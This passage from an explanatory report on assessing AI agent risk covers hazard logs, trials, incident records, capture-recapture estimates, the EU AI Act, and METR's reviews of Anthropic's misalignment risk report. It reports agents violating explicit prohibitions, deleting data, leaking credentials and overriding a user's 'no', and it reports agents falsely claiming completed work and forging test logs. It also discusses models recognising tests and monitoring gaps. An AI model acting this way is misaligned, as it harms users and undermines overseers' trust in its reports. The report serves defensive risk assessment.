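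| Simultaneous failures at scale | Sometimes | Rarely | Usually | Two events and reasoning |
| Rare severe events | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes | Arithmetic and some data |
| Silent errors | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Mostly reasoning |

#### Missing steps and late interventions

Analysts who use a SHERPA or HAZOP checklist have to ask about omissions and timing at every step, so they should find most omitted or mistimed steps, though this is still an inference. The hospital teams worked without such a checklist and left missed doses and late appointments off their lists. Trials can miss these failures if the judge looks only at the result. *Human-on-the-Bridge* points out that an agent can skip a required tool call, or make its calls in the wrong order, and still give a plausible answer. To catch this, the clinic's testers would have to read the log. In real use, people report a missing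 step mainly when they were waiting for it.

Analysts conducting an STPA routinely check for late intervention, because they examine people's commands as well as the agent's. Carlucci and colleagues used this method to identify the problem of a stop command that works but arrives too late. Microsoft warns against a related design in which the model decides when a person must review its work, because an ambiguous instruction can lead it to skip the review. Most trials wouldn't reveal either problem, because testers judge the agent, and the people supervising it know that a test is under way and have little else to do. The clinic could learn more by asking its staff, without warning, to stop the agent on a busy Friday. Public incidents such as Waymo's have revealed some delays, but this conclusion about trials is based mostly on reasoning.

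#### Safeguards that wear out

None of the three approaches is well suited to detecting drift, in which safeguards slowly weaken. FRAM can suggest how this might happen, as it did for the imagined AI lab, but nobody has confirmed those patterns. Trials are usually too short to reveal drift, and they begin with every safeguard working. Repeating the same trial after each update would reveal changes in the agent, but *Human-on-the-Bridge* notes that red-teaming is often episodic, so testers may not apply the same pressure to each new version. Even a perfectly repeated trial wouldn't show that clinicians had stopped opening the original lists, and incident records seldom capture such gradual changes. The clinic would do better to count each month how often clinicians open the lists before they approve an order.

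Approval fatigue is easier to foresee, and Bryan and Severi predicted it. They also noted that approval can fail when the agent asks permission to send an email without saying who will receive it or what it contains. The red-team exercises support the prediction about fatigue, but Microsoft doesn't say whether the people who approved the requests were ordinary users or members of the test team. A team member playing a user may give in sooner or later than a real one.

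Those exercises also involved attackers, but a clinician with 20 drafts to review before the pharmacy closes can tire without one. Trials often miss this fatigue because a simulated clinician doesn't get tired. Incident records tend to miss it too, because a report on a wrongly approved order may describe the clinician's error without mentioning the 19 drafts reviewed beforehand.

#### Broken instructions and false reports

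Incident records are good at finding cases where an agent violates a user's constraints without an attacker involved. One developer told a coding agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code," but the agent changed a configuration file and the system failed to start. Constraint violations like this one are the largest group in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection, at 40% of incidents. The Agent Incident Registry adds the Replit deletion and other failures that involved no attacker.

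Trials can reveal that an agent ignores instructions if testers include ordinary prohibitions and check whether the agent obeys them. Many coding tests check only whether the finished program works, so an agent could break the user's rules along the way and still pass. Analysts have more trouble with this failure because, although they can easily list "ignores an instruction" on a worksheet, they may also count the instruction as a safeguard, for example by assuming that a code freeze will prevent the agent from changing code. It is unknown how often analysts do this.

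After the developer complained, the same agent falsely claimed to have undone the change. Al Hasan and Biswas found 86 cases of such unsupported claims, 53 cases in which the agent also forged evidence, such as a test log, and 50 cases in which it presented flawed work as sound. They give the total as 189 incidents, but an incident can have more than one label, so the number of separate incidents may be lower.

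Neither version of Microsoft's list has its own entry for false reports of completed work. The closest entry is "hallucinations", which Bryan and Severi illustrate with a wrong melting point. Analysts can overlook this class because they think of the agent's report as feedback that reveals failures. Testers can catch false reports by comparing each claim with the log. Users have also caught many, but only those that were visibly false; a clinician who reads that the agent "checked the notes", for example, has no reason to doubt it.

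#### Combinations and crowds

Analysts can name the danger of tool combinations in general terms. According to Microsoft's summary, the top ten risks for agents listed by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, include "unsafe chaining" of legitimate tools. Identifying the particular dangerous combination is much harder when an agent has many tools. The 29 tools in Roig's tests allow 812 ordered pairs of different tools and 21,924 sequences of three. The clinic's agent has only five kinds of tool call, so an analyst could check all 20 ordered pairs.

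In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents, a developer asked an agent to find out why a web service was refusing its requests. The agent searched the developer's machine for passwords and keys, found some in a settings file, and put them into its next request, which exposed them in an outside company's logs. Reading a file and sending a request are both routine. A trial finds such a chain only if the test environment contains something worth leaking and the run lasts long enough. *Failure Modes in Agentic AI*, a workshop outline from the machine-learning conference ICML, similarly notes that single-turn tests often miss errors that build up over many steps. Some data support this view, since trials that combined several kinds of trouble have revealed failures that trials of each kind alone did not.

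Most trials miss simultaneous failures at scale because testers usually run one agent on one task. The clearest example is Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut. Another followed the January 2026 launch of OpenClaw, a freely available program for building agents. Within a week, more than 1,800 installations were leaking keys and passwords, and people found 336 malicious plugins in its marketplace. So many users had the problem at once that it was hard to overlook, and incident records tend to catch such events.

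A worksheet with one row per failure tends to miss failures that affect many copies of an agent at once. An analyst can find these by drawing the whole system and asking what all the copies share, such as the team of remote workers in San Francisco or the marketplace that OpenClaw's users shared.

#### Rare disasters and errors nobody sees

Advance analysis has its clearest advantage with rare severe events, because an analyst can list a fatal overdose before one happens. Trials of ordinary tasks would need too many runs to rule such events out, and testers can plant only hazards that somebody has thought of. Incident records cover far more use than any trial, and they include many serious cases. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 150 of their 547 incidents as critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm. But these records can't include rare events that haven't happened yet. Advance analysis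 is weaker at scoring, since analysts may list a disaster but give it so low a probability that nobody acts on it.

Silent errors leave the weakest evidence because people can't count failures they don't notice. One developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset. Without warning the developer, the agent chose a $375-a-month database meant for large companies. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, when about $30 would have been enough.

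Some errors go unnoticed because they have no immediate effect. If a clinic's agent leaves a cholesterol medicine off a patient's medication list, the patient may feel no different for years. A trial can reveal the error if the judge knows the right answer, which is possible for invented patients but difficult for cases on which clinicians disagree. Analysts can list the error in advance, but they may trust a later check to catch it even though that check depends on the same wrong summary. The only data on how many errors go unseen are indirect, such as the gap between what hospital staff report and what researchers find in patients' records.

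### Would a better analysis have listed everything?

A sceptic could argue that a careful team would have predicted all of these failures, since agents are known to disobey instructions, delete things, overstate their work and wear out the people who supervise them. On this view, hazard analysis missed the failures only because people did it badly, and trials are a slow way to find obvious problems.

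Bryan and Severi's list supports this argument. In April 2025 they imagined an agent that must add entries to a nearly full database and makes room by deleting all the existing ones. In another example, a user discussing one record says "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted its user's database. Neither example matches this case, because the Replit agent had clear instructions to change nothing. But an engineer who took either example seriously would have kept the agent away from live data, which would have prevented the loss whatever the agent's reasons.

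One can go further and compare the 2025 list with the four types of failure that Al Hasan and Biswas call the top threats.

| Type of failure | Closest entry in April 2025 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Misinterpretation of instructions; excessive agency | Partly: both concern unclear or missing limits, not an explicit prohibition |
| Destructive operation | Putting the task ahead of users' safety | Well: an example has an agent deleting data |
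| Authorization bypass | Insufficient isolation | Partly: the example has an attacker |
| Deception | Hallucinations | Poorly: nothing about false reports of the agent's own work |

This is a rough test, because the team wrote its list for all kinds of agents and the matches are debatable. Still, a large and experienced team clearly foresaw one of the four failures, came close on two, and mostly missed the fourth, which makes the others harder to notice.

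A more thorough team would no doubt have done better, but parts of the sceptic's argument fail however careful the team is. One problem is that a team can always make a list complete by making it vague. "The agent takes a harmful action" covers every past and future incident, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to build. If the entries have to be specific enough to suggest a safeguard, the list grows quickly, and so does the number of false alarms, as it did for the novices who used SHERPA on a vending machine.

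Advance analysis also can't examine components that don't exist yet. In April 2025 nobody could have examined OpenClaw's marketplace, which opened the following year. An analyst could have warned about marketplaces in general, since criminals had long hidden malicious code in ordinary software. The analysis should therefore be repeated whenever the agent gains a tool or a new source of plugins.

Even a complete list of hazards identified in advance would not show how often each failure occurs. Al Hasan and Biswas counted reports of agents losing track of the state of the work or of rules set earlier in a session. These reports fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. The researchers suspect that newer models, which can take in more text at once, caused the drop, but they couldn't confirm it. Nobody could have worked out either count from a description of the agent, and a clinic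 needs figures like these to decide whether to check every order or only a sample.

The sceptic's case is strongest where a safeguard works regardless of what caused the failure. In another coding incident, a developer was writing a filter to block offensive usernames, which required a list of offensive words. The agent objected to the words and deleted the code, even though the developer had chosen "no" when it asked for permission. Few analysts would have predicted that an agent's safety training would lead it to delete a safety feature, but software that blocks any change after a "no" would have protected the file without that prediction.

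Nobody has yet fairly tested which failures advance hazard analysis misses. In a fair test, several teams would seal their lists of predicted failures before an agent is put into use, and other people would collect its actual failures for a year. Al Hasan and Biswas have published their incidents and their method of sorting them, so much of the scoring system already exists. Their 547 incidents would be less useful as test cases because analysts may already know some of them.

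## Combining the evidence into one residual-risk judgment

Hazard analysis worksheets, trials and incident reports each provide part of the evidence about how much risk remains. Safety engineers combine this evidence in a hazard log, which is useful only if people keep correcting it. The log lists each known hazard with its causes, safeguards, evidence and current risk estimate.

### Keeping the log honest

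Each hazard in the log needs a test or a stated reason for having none. Three entries for the clinic's agent might look like this:

| Hazard | Test, or reason for having none | Reopen the entry when |
|---|---|---|
| The draft orders omit a medicine the patient needs | Trials on varied invented patients | The model changes, or a hospital changes the format of its lists |
| The draft orders are in another patient's file | Trials with pairs of patients who share a name | Anyone changes the record software or the search tool |
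| Clinicians approve orders without opening the original lists | No trial, because people take more care when they know they are being tested; a monthly count from the software instead | Workload or staffing changes |

If the reason isn't stated, a later reader can't tell whether a test was impossible, too expensive or forgotten. Carlucci and colleagues propose a similar practice for the safety policies that AI labs publish. An analyst marks each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown, and requests a specific piece of information for each unknown.

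When a failure turns up in a trial or in real use, someone matches it to the log. There are three possible results:

- **Listed.** The log described the failure and judged it about right. The clinic adds the event to its count.
- **Listed but misjudged.** The entry exists, but the failure is more frequent or more serious than the team thought, or a safeguard didn't work. The clinic corrects the entry, then checks any others that rely on the same safeguard.
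- **Absent.** Nobody had thought of it. The clinic adds an entry and looks for similar gaps.

Matching reports to listed failures takes judgment. In Kornek and colleagues' radiotherapy pilot, some reports fitted several listed failures, some summarized a series of past events, and some were duplicates from two people who had seen the same thing. A vague entry such as "agent makes a medication error" would match almost anything, so every failure would seem to have been predicted. It helps if someone who didn't write the log does the matching and counts a failure as listed only if an entry describes its mechanism.

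The search for similar gaps can be much larger than the original investigation. After its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious.

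Finding the four known incidents again was a sensible but limited check that the search worked. Four is a small number, and a search that finds incidents like these can still miss other kinds.

The clinic could run a search like this on a small scale. Suppose a duplicate patient file turns up, as at Erlangen, and the log has no entry for it. Merging the two files would fix only this case, so it would be better to look for other places where the agent assumes there is only one of something. For example, a patient may have two discharge lists from two hospital stays in a week, or two entries for the same medicine at different doses.

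A new model or tool is also a reason to return to the log, recheck the failure rates and look for new hazards. The supplier may not announce a change of model, so the clinic should require notice in its contract and record the model's version with every draft.

### From trials to patients

Suppose the clinic sees 5,000 newly discharged patients a year and shares its agent with three clinics of the same size, so the agent handles 20,000 cases a year. Before launch, testers who haven't seen the log run 1,000 trials on typical cases, each with a different invented patient. The number of faulty orders that reach patients each year is then

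faulty orders = uses per year × failure rate × (1 − catch rate)

where the catch rate is the share of faulty drafts that clinicians correct or reject.

In two of the 1,000 trials, the agent leaves out a medicine that the patient should continue. That is a failure rate of 0.2%, or 40 faulty drafts a year. If clinicians catch 80% of them, 8 reach patients.

The agent does not write orders into the wrong patient's file in any of the trials. The 3/*n* rule for zero observed failures gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of this error. At that rate, about 60 drafts a year would contain the error, and 12 of those would reach patients.

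| Failure | Times seen in 1,000 trials | Faulty drafts a year | Reach patients if clinicians catch 80% | Reach patients if clinicians catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted medicine, best estimate | 2 | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| Omitted medicine, upper bound | 2 | 126 | 25 | 63 |
| Wrong patient, upper bound | 0 | 60 | 12 | 30 |

The figures of 40 and 60 are not directly comparable, because 40 is a best estimate for the omitted medicine and 60 is an upper bound for wrong-patient orders. The upper bound for the omitted medicine is about 6.3/*n*, or 126 drafts a year, so the figures don't show that wrong-patient orders are more common. The clinics should also keep the two rows separate rather than add them, because the harm differs. A patient may do well for months without a cholesterol tablet, whereas a wrong-patient order can give one person a dangerous medicine and leave another without a necessary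 one.

The catch rate matters as much as the agent's own reliability. If it falls from 80% to 50%, two and a half times as many faulty orders reach patients, the same as if the agent had produced two and a half times as many. Yet teams often assume a catch rate. At Erlangen, Kornek and colleagues gave every check by a second person a fixed 10% chance of missing a failure. That may be reasonable when the second person looks at the same scan as the first, but the clinician here depends largely on a summary that the agent wrote.

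The clinics can measure the catch rate by planting known errors in drafts for invented patients and giving the drafts to clinicians. If the clinicians catch 40 out of 50 errors, the estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 90%. The clinics should measure each kind of error separately, because a clinician can spot another patient's birth date at a glance but will probably miss an omitted medicine if the summary omits it too.

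#### What the first months can reveal

Once the agent is in use, the clinics can compare these estimates with the drafts that clinicians reject. With 5,000 uses in the first three months, they should expect about 10 drafts with an omitted medicine, and clinicians should catch about 8. If clinicians catch only 2, the clinics can't tell from the rejections alone whether the agent did better than the trials suggested, producing only two or three faulty drafts, or whether it produced 10 and clinicians missed 8 of them.

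If 8 omissions a year get through among 20,000 cases, a random audit of 500 approved cases has only about an 18% chance of containing even one. Planting drafts with known errors is more efficient because each one provides information about the catch rate.

Planting also helps with the wrong-patient order. To show that at most one such order a year reaches a patient, even if clinicians catch only half, the clinics would need to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. That would take 30,000 clean trials of typical cases. But if the agent makes this mistake only when two patients share a name, and a shared name comes up in 1 use out of 100, then 300 clean trials with such pairs are enough.

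### Estimating what nobody has listed

These figures concern known hazards, but residual risk also includes unknown ones. Two statistical methods use the failures people have found to estimate how much they have missed.

#### The chance of a surprise

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the Good-Turing estimate while breaking codes in the Second World War. Applied to an agent, it estimates the chance that the next run will show a class of failure that no earlier run has shown:

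chance of a new class ≈ classes seen exactly once ÷ number of runs

Suppose the 1,000 trials revealed 20 classes of failure, three of which appeared only once. The estimate is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%.

To see why this works, imagine setting aside one of the 1,000 trials. It would surprise someone who had seen the other 999 only if it contained a class that appears in no other trial, which is true of three trials. If the next run resembles the earlier ones, its chance of containing a new class is about 3 in 1,000.

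At 20,000 uses a year, a 0.3% chance means that about 60 would involve classes of failure absent from the trials. The estimate can't show whether these would be 60 different failures or one failure repeated 60 times. It also rests on only three observations, so the true figure could easily be half or double. If no class had appeared exactly once, the formula would give an implausible zero chance of encountering a new class.

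The estimate also depends on how the team divides failures into classes. If the team decided that two of the three one-off failures were the same kind, only one class would have occurred exactly once, and the estimate would fall from 0.3% to 0.1% without any change in the agent. The team should therefore settle its classification rules before counting failures.

A failure that is new to the testers may already be in the analysts' log. If the analysts finished their log before the trials and included two of the three failure classes seen only once in the trials, only one of those classes was new to both groups. The chance that the next run produces a failure from a class in neither the log nor the trial results is then about 1 in 1,000, or 20 uses a year. This figure matters most because no one has designed a safeguard for those failures.

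#### The number of missing classes

Ecologists use capture-recapture to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and release them. Later they catch another batch, and the share with marks indicates how much of the population they caught the first time.

Here, the analysts' list is one catch and the trials are the other. Suppose the analysts listed 30 classes of failure, the trials revealed 20, and 12 were in both. The analysts had listed 12 of the 20 classes from the trials, or 60%. If they also listed 60% of all classes, there are 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total. A standard correction for small numbers, Chapman's estimator, gives a slightly lower result:

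total ≈ (30 + 1) × (20 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 49

Together, the analysts and testers found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 classes, so about 11 remain unseen. Because the overlap is only 12 classes, the data are compatible with anything from no missing classes to about 23.

The estimate of 11 missing classes is compatible with a 0.3% chance of a surprise because rare classes are more likely to be missing, and many rare classes can together affect only a small share of the agent's uses. Neither estimate includes severity, and one of the 11 might be a failure that kills a patient.

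#### When the methods aren't independent

The capture-recapture estimate assumes that a failure class on the analysts' list is just as likely to appear in the trials as one that isn't. This is doubtful for agents, because some failures, such as a list that doesn't load, are so obvious that both groups will find them. This increases the overlap and makes the log look more complete than it is.

The effect is stronger if the testers have read the log. Suppose they had designed their trials around it, and 18 of their 20 classes matched the analysts' list instead of 12. The estimated total would fall to 33, of which the two groups would have found 32. The clinics would conclude that they had missed only one class, even though the testers had hardly looked for anything new. The first 1,000 trials had to be blind to prevent this error.

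The estimate can also be too high, because analysts are better at finding rare disasters and trials are better at finding odd behaviour in ordinary work. If this specialisation meant that both methods found only 6 of the same classes, the estimated total would be 92, with 48 unseen, many of which might not exist.

No correction for overlap can account for classes of failure that neither method can detect, such as the slow weakening of safeguards. The 11 missing classes don't include them, so it is safer to treat 11 as a low estimate.

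Incident records offer a partial check on the estimate of 49 failure classes. Suppose ten classes appear in the first year of real use, and only six of them are among the 38 already in the log. The log would then seem to cover about 60% of the classes that occur in practice, which suggests a total of about 63. Common failures are more likely to appear in that first year, so even 63 may be too low.

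### What the law and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires a similar loop for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the current text of *Article 9*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, the provider (broadly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, adopt safeguards against them, and evaluate any further risks that monitoring reveals. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds defined beforehand. For the clinics' agent, this would mean deciding, before running the 1,000 trials, how many omitted medicines were tolerable.

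Article 9 doesn't define an acceptable risk or explain how to combine the hazards into an overall judgment. It also requires safeguards only for known or foreseeable risks, and deals separately with risks that emerge from monitoring. The more sensible reading is that a risk becomes known once monitoring reveals it, but a provider might argue that it has to evaluate such risks without having to act on them.

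The monitoring duty, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, requires providers to follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data from the organisations that use them. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. In this example, most of the useful data, such as rejected drafts, would be at the clinics, so the clinics should agree with the provider on what to share.

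In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Article 9 until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that drafts medicine orders would probably count as a medical device, so the later date would apply. The introduction to the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes.

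*Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date for the part of the Act that contains Article 72. In practice, the article applies to few systems so far, because the rules that class systems as high-risk are also postponed. Systems already on the market when those rules take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent sold to the clinics in 2026 could therefore remain outside both articles for years. A change of model might count as a significant change in design, but the Act doesn't settle this.

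Medical device makers already have a more detailed guide in ISO 14971 (2019), the international standard for managing their products' risks. It requires a manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and to estimate the risk of each hazardous situation. If the manufacturer can't estimate a probability, it must list the possible consequences and judge the risk from those. The manufacturer should prefer a safer design to protective measures, and protective measures to warnings. It must also check whether its safeguards create new risks, then weigh the overall residual risk against the device's benefits. After the device goes on sale, it must keep collecting information and look for hazards it had not recognised.

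ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed but fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The standard classifies driving situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. Manufacturers have to show that the car handles known hazardous situations acceptably and that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The standard doesn't apply to clinics, but its distinction between known and unknown hazards is useful for an agent, which can also cause harm while every component works. A manufacturer could meet the second requirement partly by driving long distances and counting surprises, much as the clinics do with the Good-Turing estimate.

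### Ways to reach a judgment

The standards do not specify how to reach a decision from a log of mixed evidence. Three approaches are common, and each suits different hazards.

#### Bayesian updating

In Bayesian updating, analysts state what they believe before the trials and then revise it in proportion to the new evidence. A simple version treats their initial belief as if it came from earlier runs. If the belief is worth *a* failures in *b* runs, and testers then see *k* failures in *n* trials, the updated failure rate is

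(*a* + *k*) ÷ (*b* + *n*)

Suppose one analyst estimates that the agent will open the wrong patient's file once in 2,000 uses, and gives that estimate the same weight as 2,000 runs. After 1,000 clean trials, the updated rate is 1 in 3,000, or about 7 faulty drafts a year. A more pessimistic analyst, who starts with a rate of 1 in 100 and gives it the weight of 100 runs, arrives at 1 in 1,100 after the same trials, or about 18 faulty drafts a year. The trials reduce the difference between the two estimates from a factor of 20 to less than a factor of 3.

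This gives the clinics a best estimate for a failure nobody has seen, whereas the 3/*n* rule gives only an upper bound. It also lets them carry over some evidence when the model changes, for instance by counting the old 1,000 trials as 100.

The danger is giving the initial belief too much weight. At the Halden nuclear simulator, one team of analysts estimated a 2.5% chance of failure for a task that all seven crews then failed. Those failures would have raised the estimate to only 17% if the team had treated it as worth 40 runs, but to 65% if the team had treated it as worth four. A low weight is usually wise because analysts' probability estimates have a poor record.

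#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims until each one rests on something people can check. For the clinics, the main claim might be that patients receive no more faulty orders than they did before the clinics started using the agent. That would depend on claims that the log covers the serious hazards, that the agent seldom drafts faulty orders, that clinicians catch most of the faulty orders it does draft, and that somebody would notice if any of this changed.

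Writing out the argument shows where it is weak. The clinics have 1,000 trials to support the claim about drafts but perhaps only 50 planted errors to support the claim about clinicians, so they would probably learn more from another 50 planted errors than from another 1,000 trials.

A safety case can also include evidence that doesn't fit into a formula, such as a software rule that makes a failure impossible. The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want the system approved. They can make a convincing argument without looking hard for objections, so an outsider should review it.

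#### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in this way about catastrophic harm from the company's models. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Another claim is that Anthropic has considered the relevant threats adequately, which corresponds to the clinics' question about missing classes. The section also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

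Anthropic concluded that the risk was low as of July 2026. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

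An outside reader of the public report would have had trouble reaching the same view. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They relied solely on the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

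How long a risk should stay accepted depends on why it was accepted. If the risk is low because safeguards work well, a somewhat more capable model may also be safe with the same safeguards. An argument that the model can't do much harm weakens with every improvement in the model, and the reviewers doubted that Anthropic would notice when the argument stopped holding. The clinics rely partly on this kind of argument, because their agent has no tool for sending orders to the pharmacy. That is good evidence that the agent is safe now, but it would no longer apply if someone added the tool.

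METR has more than once judged the size of a risk separately from the quality of the argument about it. METR (2026) found that the section of Anthropic's February report on AI that automates research and development didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was "very low". In November, METR reviewed the August version of that section with access to much more of the company's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to prompt action while the risk is still low, so a company that is slow to recognise the crossing loses some of the time the threshold was meant to provide.

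#### Qualitative acceptance

Sometimes there is no good basis for estimating a probability. Carlucci and colleagues considered quantitative modelling for the loss of control over AI systems inside a lab, but rejected it because there is no established way to break such an event into steps with measurable probabilities, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature. For omitted medicines, by contrast, the clinics know the steps and can count the failures.

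When there are no numbers, people can still decide by rule. One useful rule for the clinics would be that no single mistake should be enough to send a potentially fatal order to a patient. Analysts can check this with a fault tree.

The fault tree has to include unsafe commands as well as broken parts. Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, added unsafe commands from an STPA to the fault tree of a hypothetical water supply system in a nuclear power plant. The original tree contained 36 combinations of failures that would stop the supply, all of them hardware failures. The expanded tree contained 256, of which 120 combined an unsafe command with a hardware failure and 100 involved no hardware failure.

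Adding events to a tree nearly always creates more combinations, so the increase from 36 to 256 doesn't mean that the plant is seven times as dangerous. Williams and Clark assigned no probabilities and used the results to decide where to look. Eight of the system's 18 digital components didn't appear in any combination, so engineers could concentrate on the other ten.

At the clinics, a daily dose of methotrexate would pass the single-mistake rule, because it would reach a patient only if the agent drafted it, the ordering software missed the excessive dose, and the clinician approved it. Treating two different medicines as the same one might not pass, because that error also misleads the clinician, and the ordering software may not flag the resulting order. The clinics have good reason to add a program that compares the active ingredients on the three lists without using the agent's matches,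 even if this mistake has never appeared in a trial.

Rules like this are easy to apply and hard to manipulate with optimistic estimates. But they help little with common, less serious failures, where the clinics have to decide how many are too many.

### The clinics' decision

The clinics can use failure rates to judge the common errors and the single-mistake rule to judge the potentially fatal ones, then combine the evidence in a safety case. They also need to know how well staff did the job before the agent. Suppose an audit of 1,000 cases staff handled without the agent finds 10 in which a patient went without a necessary medicine. At that rate, there would be 200 in 20,000 cases. The best estimate for the agent is 8 and the pessimistic estimate is 63, so either would be a clear improvement.

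The comparison is less reassuring for wrong-patient orders. If staff almost never made this mistake, up to 12 or 30 a year would be unacceptable. The clinics can add the worksheet's remedy, an automatic match of name, birth date and record number, without waiting for more trials. Testers can then run the 300 trials with patients who share a name to check that the match works.

The clinics roughly estimate that failures nobody has listed would occur in 20 uses a year, but they don't know how serious those failures would be. They could reasonably accept this risk for six months while a clinician approves every order, if staff can stop the agent and reverse its recent orders. The written decision should name the person who accepted the risk and list the events that would end that acceptance, such as a new model, a new tool, a serious injury, or a catch rate below 70% for the planted drafts.

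It should also state that the figure of 8 omitted medicines depends on the clinicians' review. Without that review, the estimate would rise to 40, or higher if the agent also acted less safely, as the model tested by Shang and colleagues did.
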